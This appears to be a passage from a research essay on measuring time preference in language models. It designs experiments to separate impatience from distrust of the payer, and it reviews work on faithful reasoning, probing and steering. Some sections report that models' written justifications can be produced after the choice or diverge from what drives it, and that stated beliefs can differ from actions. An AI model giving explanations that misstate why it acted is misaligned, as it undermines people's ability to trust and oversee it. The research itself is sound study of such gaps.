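| Change to the offer | Impatient chooser | Doubtful chooser |
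|---|---|---|
| None | $105.13 | $105.13 |
| The delay becomes two years | $110.52 | $110.52 |
| The expected failure rate rises by two percentage points | $107.25 | $107.25 |
| The expected failure rate halves | $105.13 | $102.53 |
| A guarantee removes all risk of failure | $105.13 | $100.00 |

The composite predicts the first three rows correctly even when the cause is unknown. This includes a fall in trust if its size in percentage points is known, because the fall adds the same amount to both totals. The last two rows depend on the initial amount of doubt, which the composite doesn't reveal. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) finds that, for dynamic choice models in general, choice data give an exact answer to only a narrow set of such questions.

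The objection therefore holds for a model that will face the same kind of payer under the same conditions, but not for one that will deal with banks, strangers and insured accounts, because a composite measured with one payer need not apply to another. Michaelson and colleagues found that human choices shifted when they varied the character making the offer.

Distinguishing impatience from distrust matters even more to someone who will act on the inferred preference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commentary on Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, compares the case with a theory in which invisible angels move particles exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can use either theory because the predictions are identical, but two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour and still call for very different help. Suppose an assistant can obtain a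 guaranteed $103 in a year for someone who has always chosen $100 now over an ordinary payer's promise of $103 in a year. The assistant should take the $100 if the person is impatient, but doing so leaves them $3 worse off if they only doubted they would be paid.

Knowing the belief can also be useful in itself. In Baccelli's version of the example, the husband is a surgeon who knows the operation, and his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to it. A user whose assistant turns down a delayed payment may want to know whether the assistant expects the payer to default, because that would affect any other business the user has with the payer.

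## Experiments that separate the explanations

Choices between dated sums can't by themselves separate impatience from other causes, such as distrust of the payer, so an experimenter has to change something besides the sums and dates. Moving the money into escrow, for example, should matter to a chooser who doubts the payer but not to one who is only impatient. A convenient measure is the premium the chooser requires for waiting, as a percentage of the smaller sum. Someone indifferent between $100 now and $102 in a month requires a premium of 2 per cent. If a change to the offer removes one cause, the part of the premium due to that cause should disappear and the rest should remain.

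### Later dates and larger sums

A front-end delay moves both payment dates later by the same amount, without changing the sums or the payer. The premium for waiting disappears if it came from one-off distrust, present bias or the trouble of collecting a later payment, but remains if it came from a steady time preference, a constant hazard rate or a savings rate.

The experimenter also needs to ask the immediate version of the question, because only the difference between the two answers shows what the front-end delay removed. Neither Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment nor the investment question that Rios-Sialer and colleagues put to 30 models included an immediate payment for comparison.

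Raising both sums in proportion separates a fixed cost from anything that reduces the payment's value by a percentage. With no other discounting, a fixed cost of $1.25 makes a chooser indifferent between $100 now and $101.25 in a month, a premium of 1.25 per cent. When the immediate sum is $10,000, the indifference amount is $10,001.25, a premium of about a hundredth of one per cent. A one-off discount of 1.23 per cent for distrust also gives $101.25 for the smaller sum, but gives $10,125 for the larger one.

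Both accounts fit Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers when combined with an underlying rate of 9.92 per cent. They differ on a one-month question about $10,000, where the model should switch at about $10,084 if it allows for a cost and at about $10,209 if it distrusts the payer. Nobody appears to have asked the model this question. Even then, distrust could grow with the stake, because a payer who can easily find $100 may struggle to find $10,000, and this could hide the fall in the cost relative to the stake. Holding the money in escrow at both stakes would prevent that.

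### Who pays, and who has to collect

Suppose the question names the payer and gives its record. Payer A made 99 of its last 100 payments, and payer B made 90. The dates, the sum available now, the savings rate and the trouble of collecting are the same for both. In the formula X = (S + c) × e^(rT) / p(T), everything except the chance of payment therefore cancels when the experimenter compares the two indifference amounts:

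X_B(T) / X_A(T) = p_A(T) / p_B(T)

A chooser who takes the records at face value and applies them to any delay requires 10 per cent more from payer B, whether the delay is a month or five years. If the gap widens with the delay, the chooser expects the risk to build up over time. The comparison can therefore separate one-off distrust from a risk that accumulates with delay, which Michaelson and colleagues could not do with a single fitted k for each person. It doesn't show how much the chooser distrusted the unnamed payer in the original question.

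Comparing a named payer with an unnamed one can mix up the effect of trust with an aversion to unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* offered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a choice between a bet with even odds and one with unknown odds, and the model strongly preferred the even odds. Such a model might wait more often when the prompt states a payer's record, even if the record is no better than the model would have guessed. Stating a record for both payers avoids this problem.

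Escrow puts the money with a third party that must release it on the date. This removes the risk that the payer defaults, but the user may still have to remember the payment and claim it. Automatic payment does the reverse, because the money reaches the user's account without any action, provided the payer is still solvent. An experimenter can use them separately and together. A chooser with a one-off distrust of 1 per cent and a $1 collection cost requires these sums in place of $100 now:

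| | User must claim the payment | Payment is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Payer holds the money | $102.02 | $101.01 |
| Money is in escrow | $101.00 | $100.00 |

The experiment doesn't fully separate the explanations if the chooser also thinks the user might forget to claim the money, a risk Gemini cited in its written reasons. Paying the money automatically removes both that risk and the effort of claiming it. The question should also specify who receives any interest on the escrow account, since a chooser might otherwise expect more than the stated sum.

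In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) came close to combining escrow and automatic payment in an experiment with 500 people. They credited food-delivery vouchers to winners' accounts within ten hours, whatever the voucher's date, so winners could see a voucher but use it only during a set week. They sent reminders a day before that week began and a day before it ended. Participants still discounted short delays steeply and long delays less steeply, which suggests that neither distrust of the payer nor the effort of claiming explains the whole pattern in humans. But only one participant in four received a voucher, so even the "certain" options were risky, which may have weakened any certainty effect.

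### Risk on the earlier payment

Applying the same stated risk to both payments doesn't change choices based on impatience, distrust or market rates, because the probability cancels. It does change the choices of someone who overweights certainty, as the Keren and Roelofsma experiment suggested people do. A single, immediate draw should decide whether the chosen payment goes ahead. If the user had to wait a month for the result, they would bear the trouble of waiting even when they lost, and a fixed waiting cost of $1 would raise the required sum by $2 at a 50 per cent chance of payment.

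A model may treat a stated 50 per cent chance as covering every risk, including default. Saying instead that a coin toss first decides whether the offer goes ahead leaves the other doubts in place. But if the model evaluates only what happens after the toss, it will treat the $100 as certain again, so the certainty effect may survive. Testing both versions would show whether the wording matters.

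When the Qwen3 model in *Sparks of Rationality* reasoned in writing, it took stated probabilities almost exactly at face value in choices without delays. If it does the same with delayed payments, it should require nearly the same premium with the coin as without it.

An experiment can also make the earlier payment depend on the payer's honesty. Suppose the user chooses between a $100 cheque they can cash today and a larger cheque, for $X, dated a month from now, both drawn on the same account. If the account is fake, both cheques are worthless. A chooser who puts the chance of this at 5 per cent compares 0.95 × $X with 0.95 × $100, so it requires no premium. A present-biased chooser with a beta of 0.95 requires $105.26, because the $100 is still available today. This design separates one-off distrust from present bias, which a front-end delay cannot do.

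The shared account has two limits. A genuine account may still run out of money during the month, so any premium for that hazard remains. The shared account also makes the $100 uncertain, which lowers a premium caused by a certainty effect as well as one caused by one-off distrust. The coin helps with the second problem because it should lower the premium if the certainty effect is responsible, but not if one-off distrust is.

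### A savings rate, and a second question a year later

In their competency test, Fish and colleagues instructed models to use a stated interest rate. A model that follows the instruction will switch at the right sum whether it is otherwise patient, impatient or distrustful, so the test measures competence and can't distinguish time preference from distrust.

An experimenter can test the market explanation by stating the interest rate, for example by saying that the user's savings account pays 2 per cent in one version and 8 per cent in another. A model that compares the offer with the account will require $102.02 in a year in the first version and $108.33 in the second. A model that ignores banks and has a pure time preference of 5 per cent will require $105.13 in both. If the required amount changed with the account rate, that would show that the model uses the rate, but the model could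 still have a time preference, because an impatient adviser who knows about borrowing and saving would follow the bank too. The model might also respond to any percentage in the question, which the experimenter could check by stating an equally prominent but irrelevant one, such as the user's sales-tax rate.

Repeating a question later tests whether the chooser keeps to a plan. The experimenter offers $100 in 12 months or more in 13, waits a year, and asks again when the $100 is available. If present bias is the only cause of discounting, a chooser with a beta of 0.95 requires no premium for the extra month the first time and $5.26 the second time. A fixed cost of waiting and a certainty effect also raise the second premium, since the $100 is now immediate and certain. One-off distrust doesn't raise it if the chooser learns from events, because the available $100 shows that the payer was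 honest.

For a language model, the experimenter has to write this history into the second question. If the conversation includes the model's earlier answer, the model may repeat it for consistency. A second version should give the history of the promise but omit the earlier answer. Comparing the two versions would show how strongly the earlier answer influences the later one.

### The same calculation with no waiting

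None of these changes removes the possibility that a chooser handles delays badly. Enke and colleagues tested this with a version of the discounting problem that had no delay. They asked people to value amounts such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step removed 4 per cent of what was left and the result was payable immediately. The correct value is $50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64. Each step stood for one month in a matching question about delayed money, and the longest delay was seven years.

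Five hundred people answered both kinds of question, in random order. For the shrinking problems, they had a 20 per cent chance of a bonus based on one of their answers. The delay questions were hypothetical, with instructions to assume payment was certain. The main comparison used only the task each person did first, which was the delay task for 254 people and the shrinking task for 246.

Impatience plays no part in the shrinking problems, since all the money is paid immediately and any wrong answer loses money. People still undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. Enke and colleagues measured implied annual impatience, the percentage of a payment's value lost per year according to people's answers. It fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay and by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps of shrinking. The decline was therefore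 86 per cent as steep when no waiting was involved.

Fitting the beta-delta formula to the shrinking problems gave the correct delta, 0.96 per step, but a beta of 0.85 instead of 1. At those values, people treated $50 shrunk once as worth $40.80, when it was worth $48. An economist who saw the same numbers for delayed money would normally report a strong present bias.

People who undervalued shrunken sums also tended to undervalue delayed ones (correlation 0.34). The researchers asked a separate group of 645 people how sure they were of their valuations, and repeated some questions. In answers that were both confident and consistent, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as steeply as in the rest. Writing the sums or dates as algebra problems, with a 25-second time limit, made the pattern stronger.

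The 86 per cent is not the share of ordinary discounting that comes from error, because two different causes can produce similar slopes, and confident people may also differ from unsure ones in their preferences. The list of answers, which ran in $2 steps from the full sum down to $2, may have contributed too. Since $50 shrunk 84 times is worth only $1.62, a careless answer to that question could only be too high. For $50 shrunk once, nearly all the wrong answers on the list were too low. Careless answers would therefore have produced some of the pattern, and a list with different limits might have produced less of it.

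Front-end delays, by contrast, had opposite effects in the two tasks. Moving both payments four or six months later lowered implied annual impatience by 4.2 points in the delay task, but adding the same number of steps to both options in the shrinking task raised it by 3.8 points. The effect in the delay task was also unrelated to how unsure people were. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring present bias with a front-end delay rather than from the shape of the discount curve, because errors in handling the length of a wait largely cancel when both questions use the same length. The fall in Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate between one month and six months is evidence from the curve's shape, so such errors could explain it.

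Failing the shrinking problems would show that a model can produce apparent discounting by miscalculating. Passing them would be less informative, because the model might calculate correctly when a problem is clearly arithmetic but still use a rule of thumb when the question is about waiting.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predicted change in the premium if each explanation were the only reason for discounting. The starting point is a choice between money now and money in a month from an unnamed payer, and the chooser believes what the question says. "Growing hazard" means a constant, known hazard rate, so the chance of failure grows with the delay. "Asked again" compares the chooser's answer a year later with their original answer about the same two dates.

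| Explanation | Front-end delay | Sums 100 times larger | More reliable payer | Escrow | Automatic payment | Same 50% risk on both | Lower savings rate stated | Both cheques on one account | Asked again | No waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | same | same | same | same | same | same | same | same | same | gone |
| Present bias | gone | same | same | same | same | same | same | same | rises | gone |
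| Growing hazard | same | same | falls | gone | same | same | same | same | same | gone |
| One-off distrust | gone | same | falls | gone | same | same | same | gone | same | gone |
| Certainty effect | falls | same | falls | gone | same | falls | same | falls | rises | gone |
| Fixed cost | gone | nearly gone | same | same | gone | same | same | same | rises | gone |
| Market rate | same | same | same | same | same | same | falls | same | same | gone |
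| Error | same | unclear | same | same | same | may rise | unclear | same | same | stays |

No two rows are identical, so the full set of changes could identify any single cause if the assumptions held. Pure time preference and the market rate are the hardest pair to separate, because they differ only in the savings-rate column and an impatient chooser may also respond to the savings rate. The predictions for error are the least certain because they depend on the rule being used. A rule such as "never wait for less than two dollars" would make the premium fall at larger stakes, but another rule might not.

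### An invented data set

The figures in this example are invented. An experimenter offers a model $100 now or a larger sum in a month, and changes one feature of the offer at a time. Each cell shows the percentage of 200 answers in which the model chose the later payment, with the order of the options swapped in half of them.

| Version of the offer | 0.5% extra | 1% extra | 1.5% extra | 2% extra | 2.5% extra | Premium required |
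|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 15 | 50 | 85 | 2.0% |
| Sums 100 times larger | 1 | 5 | 16 | 49 | 86 | 2.0% |
| Coin decides whether the offer goes ahead | 2 | 5 | 17 | 51 | 84 | 2.0% |
| Money in escrow | 15 | 50 | 86 | 97 | 99 | 1.0% |
| Both cheques on one account | 16 | 51 | 84 | 96 | 99 | 1.0% |
| Both payments a year later | 50 | 85 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 0.5% |

The premium is the point where half the answers choose the later payment, estimated by drawing a straight line between the results for neighbouring offers. With 200 answers per offer, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points either way for each premium and about 0.14 for the difference between two premiums.

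The premium does not change with the larger sums, so a fixed cost can account for at most about 14 cents of the original $2. The coin also makes no difference, which is evidence against a certainty effect.

Escrow lowers the premium by one point, so about half of it came from doubt about payment. Escrow removes both one-off distrust of delayed payment and any hazard, meaning a risk of non-payment that grows with the delay. Putting both cheques on one account removes only the one-off distrust, yet it lowers the premium by the same amount. The hazard can therefore add no more than about 0.14 points a month, or 1.7 per cent a year, and nearly all the doubt is a belief that one delayed payment in a hundred never comes.

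With the doubt gone, the model still chooses the later payment only if it is at least 1 per cent larger. When both payments come a year later, 0.5 per cent is enough, so the other half point depends on the $100 being immediate. A beta of 0.995 would produce that difference. The half point that remains at the later dates corresponds to a rate of 6 per cent a year.

These data don't show whether the 6 per cent is pure time preference or a comparison with a savings account. The next step would be to state different account rates, but if the premium changed with them, the model's own patience would remain unknown. The effect of immediacy might be a present bias or a habit of favouring options that contain the word "now". The experimenter could check this by writing today's date instead. None of these changes shows whether the model is expressing its own preference or estimating what a typical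 user would want.

### Cues, recognition and wording

In the invented example, the model treated every description as true. A real model may treat the word "guaranteed" as unreliable, or ignore it. The small Qwen model that took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week might have been extremely impatient or given the guarantee no weight. The word could also push a model toward the later payment, because a question that stresses how safe that payment is may read as a hint to choose it.

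Comparing a sound guarantee with a worthless one can show whether a model responds to the protection or only to the word "guarantee". In one version of the question, a large bank guarantees the payment, and in the other, a company with no money does. If the model waits more often in both versions than it does without a guarantee, it is responding to the word. If it waits more often only with the bank, it is responding to the protection. A model that responds to neither may already trust the payer, ignore guarantees, or be too impatient for a guarantee to matter. Repeating the question with a payer the model has good reason to distrust would narrow down these explanations.

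Experimenters can't assume that a phrase will shift a model's choices in the direction or by the amount they intend. Some models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, including GPT-4o, applied higher discount rates when told to take a future-oriented view. The Qwen3 model in *Sparks of Rationality* never gambled when told to feel mild fear, however good the odds. A long description of how a payer might default could therefore make a model more cautious in general, instead of changing only its estimate of that payer's default risk.

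A separate problem is that a model may recognise a discounting experiment and give the answer it associates with one. The experimenter can instead place the same sums and dates inside an ordinary task, such as deciding whether a customer should take a $100 refund today or a $102 refund next month. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that framing affected how models divided money with another player in games. Most models split the money equally, but hiding the social context moved them towards maximising their own payoff.

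Disguising an experimental question as a choice about a shop refund may change the model's answer because shops have reputations, not only because the model no longer recognizes the experiment. The premiums in the two settings therefore needn't match. A better check is whether escrow or a front-end delay changes the premium by a similar amount in both. If escrow matters only in the question that looks like an experiment, the effect probably comes from the model's expectations about such experiments.

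Researchers should report the results for each order of the options separately in every version of the offer, as well as the average across orders. A manipulation can introduce an order effect that was absent from the original question, as adding a deadline did for the small Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied.

Experiments also need to vary the wording. Two hundred answers to one sentence about escrow give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that sentence, but they are only one test of escrow. Writing ten descriptions of the same arrangement and counting each description as one observation gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty about escrow's effect.

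### What researchers have tried on models

No published study appears to have tested language models with the whole set of changes, or even to have crossed escrow with automatic payment. Nor does any appear to have used a shared account, a common risk on both payments, a second question about a surviving promise, or the shrinking problems. The literature is new and scattered, so an isolated example may exist. Researchers have stated an interest rate as an instruction, and the Qwen3 steering study described earlier varied the scale of the sums, but neither change shows how much of a model's discounting comes from doubt.

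In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracked the models' willingness to take risks. Pushing the activity towards risk aversion raised the implied discount rate, and pushing it towards risk seeking lowered it. We would expect this if the models treat delayed payments as risky, but the same push might also make a model favour the cautious-sounding option in any question. Repeating the experiment with the money in escrow would help to distinguish these explanations, because escrow should shrink any effect caused by doubt about the payer.

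Experimenters can also test the method on a model whose preferences they know. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. Experimenters could train one copy of a model to discount at 5 per cent a year and another to expect 5 per cent of promises to fail each year, then give both to a researcher who doesn't know which is which. If the researcher can't tell them apart using the escrow question, the question is unlikely to be reliable on a model whose reasons nobody knows.

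## Stated reasons, stated probabilities and internal representations

A model's choices between earlier and later payments do not reveal how likely it thinks the later payment is. A researcher can look for that belief more directly by asking the model for its reasons, asking it for a probability, or examining its internal activations while it answers.

### Gemini's reasons for taking the $100

In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, and Fish and colleagues published its explanation. Gemini attributed the choice to "liquidity preference and risk aversion". It wrote that cash would help in an emergency, and that if the user waited, the payer might default, someone might make an administrative error, or the user might forget to claim the money. It added that for most users the extra $5 would not be worth waiting a month and keeping track of the payment.

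In the choice rule d(T) × p(T) × v(X) − c > v(S), a possible emergency raises v(S), a possible default lowers p(T), and keeping track of the payment adds to c. Gemini's explanation mentions all three but gives a size only for the burden of waiting, and its other choices contradict that size. If waiting cost the user more than $5, the model should have refused the $105 every time, but it accepted in the other 19 trials. Its indifference amount was about $102.09, so all its reasons for preferring early money were usually worth about $2 in total.

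The reasons were also equally true in all 20 trials, so they can't explain why this trial came out differently. Randomness in text generation probably caused the different choice, and Gemini then wrote a justification for it. Gemini had probably chosen before it wrote any of the published text, because the explanation begins "I have selected" and the researchers used the default setting, under which Gemini reasons before writing its answer.

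### Whether written reasoning drives the choice

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how choices form while a model reasons in writing. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a direction, to see which move it favoured at each stage.

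The favoured move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the researchers could also find the point at which the text committed to a move, the model's preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Using the written commitment to date the decision would therefore place it far too late.

The text still affected the choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model always switched to that move if its eventual choice had a probability below 70 per cent. It switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Written reasoning can therefore influence a choice even if it doesn't fully explain it. But the inserted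 sentences named a move without giving a reason for it, so the result doesn't show how much a remark such as "the payer might default" would affect a choice.

Other researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's text acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses this approach to measure how far the thinking text of open-weight reasoning models diverges from their final answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) points out that figures for how often models explain themselves faithfully also depend on the classifier that judges the text, so these figures need careful interpretation. In 2025, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, argued that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful in this sense.

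Gemini's stated reasons are best treated as hypotheses. If the risk of default affects its choices, putting the money in escrow should lower the sum it requires to wait. Counting how often its explanations mention default would be weaker evidence. Default is an obvious justification for taking the $100, so a model that chose it for some other reason would still cite default, and refusals to wait would occur alongside mentions of default even if the risk had no effect on the choice.

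### Dividing out a stated probability

Asking for a probability gives a number that the researcher can use in a calculation. If value is proportional to money and collecting the payment costs nothing, the composite discount function is D(T) = d(T) × p(T). Dividing D(T) by the model's stated probability of payment should leave d(T). In annual rates, the calculation is

remaining annual rate = implied annual rate + ln p(T) / T

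The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so any doubt reduces the rate left to explain. Fish and colleagues did not ask for probabilities of payment, so the table shows how much of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's measured rates would remain if the model had stated the probability in the first column.

| Stated chance of payment (invented) | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
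| 100% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| 99% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 98% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| 95% | −36.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

At a delay of one month, each percentage point of doubt about payment lowers the inferred annual discount rate by about twelve points. A model that put the chance of payment at 98.6 per cent would look fairly impatient if it rounded its answer to 99, and almost perfectly patient if it rounded to 98. If it rounded to 95, it would seem to strongly prefer later payment. The method works better at long delays because rounding matters less, although the chance of being paid in five years is also harder to judge.

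The question has to cover every way the payment could fail. If the researcher asks only whether the payer will default, the answer leaves out the chance that the user forgets to claim the money. The rate that remains after the division may also reflect interest, inconvenience or a shortage of cash, so it is not necessarily pure time preference.

Dividing by p also assumes that the model gives a 99 per cent chance 99 per cent of the weight of certainty. The Berlin students' weighting curve gives such a chance only 94 per cent of that weight. If Gemini weighed chances in the same way and stated a 99 per cent chance at one month, the remaining rate would be about minus 51 per cent a year instead of 12.7 per cent. Estimating the remaining rate therefore requires both the model's stated belief and a separate measurement of how it weighs risk.

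### When stated probabilities don't guide the choice

The calculation also fails if the model states one probability and chooses as if it held another. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found such a gap in financial advice. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The models had to work out from past payoffs whether the stock was good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance.

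Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from marriage proposals to terrorist attacks, and the instructions said they had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model learned what the stock had paid and stated the probability that it was a good one.

More positive pictures made the models choose the stock more often. Zheng puts the effect at 16.8 percentage points, which is ten times the estimated effect of moving up one decile in positivity. Moving from the lowest decile to the highest takes only nine steps, which gives 15.1 points. The stated probabilities changed by only about 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct values. Even when the stated probability was the same, the models were more likely to choose the stock after a positive picture.

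If a model states probability p that the stock is good, the stock's expected payoff at that probability is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. The models often bought the stock at lower probabilities, and still did when Zheng removed the pictures or told them to base the choice only on their stated probability. A liking for risk could explain those purchases without any conflict between belief and choice. But a fixed liking for risk can't explain why the pictures mattered, since the odds and payoffs were the same whichever picture the model saw.

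The timing of the questions leaves some doubt about whether the pictures changed beliefs. The models stated their probabilities at the end of each round, after seeing the stock's payoff, so a picture could have briefly raised a model's confidence in the stock without this showing in its stated probability. When Zheng asked for the probabilities right after the picture, they shifted slightly, but the pictures still affected choices much more. This difference was smaller in the GPT-5.4 models than in the older ones.

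None of these choices involved a delay. If the same thing happens with delayed payments, dividing out a stated probability would give misleading results. Suppose a model puts the chance of payment in a month at 99 per cent whatever the surrounding text, but requires $102 after a gloomy story and $101 after a cheerful one. The calculation would give a time preference of about 12 per cent a year after the gloomy story and about zero after the cheerful one, even though the offer and the stated probability were the same.

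Okcu and colleagues found a similar separation in the grid between what a model reports and what it does. They asked gpt-oss-20b factual questions about its surroundings at different stages of its reasoning. The model's favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of six answers about its current situation switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it.

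### Reading and steering a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside open-weight models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something, such as whether a text is about the short or the long term. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

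Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. The researcher picks a direction, which is another list of numbers of the same length, and adds a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. If the model's choices change, the direction affects them, whatever the researcher calls it.

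Rios-Sialer and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from 2025. They also copied activations from one question into another to see which parts of the model changed its choice. Four methods of locating temporal preference pointed to layers 17 to 35, about the upper half of the model, with one component of layer 24 especially important. When a question named a time horizon, the activations were ordered by its length, from seconds to centuries. Just before the model began its answer, this ordering was replaced by a simple split between short-term and long-term preference.

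The probe was most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2 per cent, but steering there had little effect. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, steering with a strength of 50 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. If the model had only two possible answers, that would raise the share of long-term ones from about 54 to 80 per cent. At a strength of 60, the model's writing got worse.

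These results show that researchers can shift a small model towards long-term answers by steering its internal representations, but not which term in the choice rule changed. The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting short-term with long-term options. A model might favour the long-term option because it discounts delayed rewards only slightly, because it assigns a high probability to their delivery, or because it has adopted the tone of a strategic planner. In open-ended writing, steering shifted the tone from emergency response to strategic planning. Layers 19 to 31 also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so these layers don't represent only time.

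The same model also often chose a payment that would arrive after the deadline. Its activations represented the time horizon, but the model did not reliably use that information. Finding a belief about the payer with a probe would therefore not prove that the belief affected the choice.

### One risk axis, several explanations

The "risk axis" that Leng and Nguyen linked to discounting is a single direction in a model's activations that orders the model's lottery choices. They found it by prompting several language models to give cautious or adventurous answers about lotteries and fitting a probe to the activations. Steering the models along this axis changed their implied discount rates, but it only weakly affected how they divided money with another player, and that effect varied by model.

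Leng and Nguyen concluded that the models have learned a probabilistic relationship between risk and patience. In the abstract for a January 2026 talk, Leng described the steering result as causal evidence that the axis is "part of the decision mechanism". The steering supports a causal claim because the researchers changed the activations and kept the questions the same. But the claim is about the direction they steered along, which may represent more than an attitude to risk.

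The link could come from doubt about payment, but risk aversion can raise the implied rate even when payment is certain. Suppose a risk-averse chooser values x dollars at v(x) = x^a, with a below one. If the chooser has a pure time preference ρ and trusts the payer completely, it is indifferent when

S^a = e^(−ρT) × X^a, so X = S × e^(ρT/a)

The implied annual rate is therefore ρ/a. With ρ at 5 per cent and value proportional to money, the chooser requires $105.13 in a year to give up $100 now. If value is instead the square root of the sum, a is one half and the chooser requires $110.52. The implied rate doubles, although neither the chooser's patience nor its trust in the payer has changed.

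An even simpler possibility is that the push changes how attractive large numbers are. The riskier lottery usually offers the larger prize, and the later payment is always the larger sum. If the push made models favour larger numbers, they would look both more willing to take risks and more patient.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then measured their questionnaire answers about risk and their behaviour in two gambling games. Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risk affected both. But after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities, those directions kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour. Removing the same cues from Leng and Nguyen's axis would show how much of its effect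 on discounting depends on them.

The axis might also represent a cautious style of answering, which a model could adopt without estimating any probability. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that prompting a model to be more risk-averse also changed its internal activity on other financial topics, including passive investing. The largest of these side effects was about half the size of the change in risk aversion. A direction built by contrasting cautious with adventurous prompts could also pick up such associations.

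In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found that steering directions built for different traits can have much the same effect. Yap built directions for five traits in a Qwen model, including persistence, deference and attitude to risk. Steering along any of them mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or deferred to the user. The risk probe predicted its trait about as well as the probe for eagerness to use tools, but steering along the risk direction only made the model do less. Yap tested one model on agent tasks, so the result may not hold for choices about lotteries and delayed payments.

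The weak effect on sharing money is only slight evidence against the cautious-style explanation. It shows that the push didn't change every economic answer, but dividing money with another player involves no gamble, and it isn't clear which division a cautious model would choose.

Leng and Nguyen also note that the link is the opposite of the usual human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. This comparison is limited because the human pattern comes from comparing different people, who also differ in income, education and much else, whereas steering changes one model and holds everything outside it fixed. Making a particular person more risk-averse might also make that person less patient.

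### Measuring doubt from the inside

Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaire results also bear on whether researchers can trust a model's stated beliefs. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving or cautious people changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not reliably change its behaviour in any of the 40. Directions built from the model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. By combining the two kinds, the researchers could often make a model say it was more willing to take risks while it took fewer. A model's stated doubt about a payer might likewise differ from the doubt that affects its choices, though nobody appears to have tested this.

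Researchers would have to build a direction for doubt from questions that differ only in the payer's reliability. The direction should work for payers they didn't use to build it. Steering the model towards doubt should raise the sum it requires from an ordinary payer, but not the sum it requires when the money is in escrow and reaches the user automatically. It also shouldn't change the model's choices between safe and risky lotteries. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions built from choices in one of two gambling games kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so a direction that worked for refunds might not work for loans.

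If a direction passed these tests, researchers could use it to estimate the missing belief. They could take readings for payers with stated records, such as one default in 100 promises or one in 20, and compare them with the reading for an unnamed payer. This would give an approximate probability without relying on the model's own report. To remove the effect of that probability from the discount rate, they would still need to know how much weight the model gives a 99 per cent chance compared with certainty.
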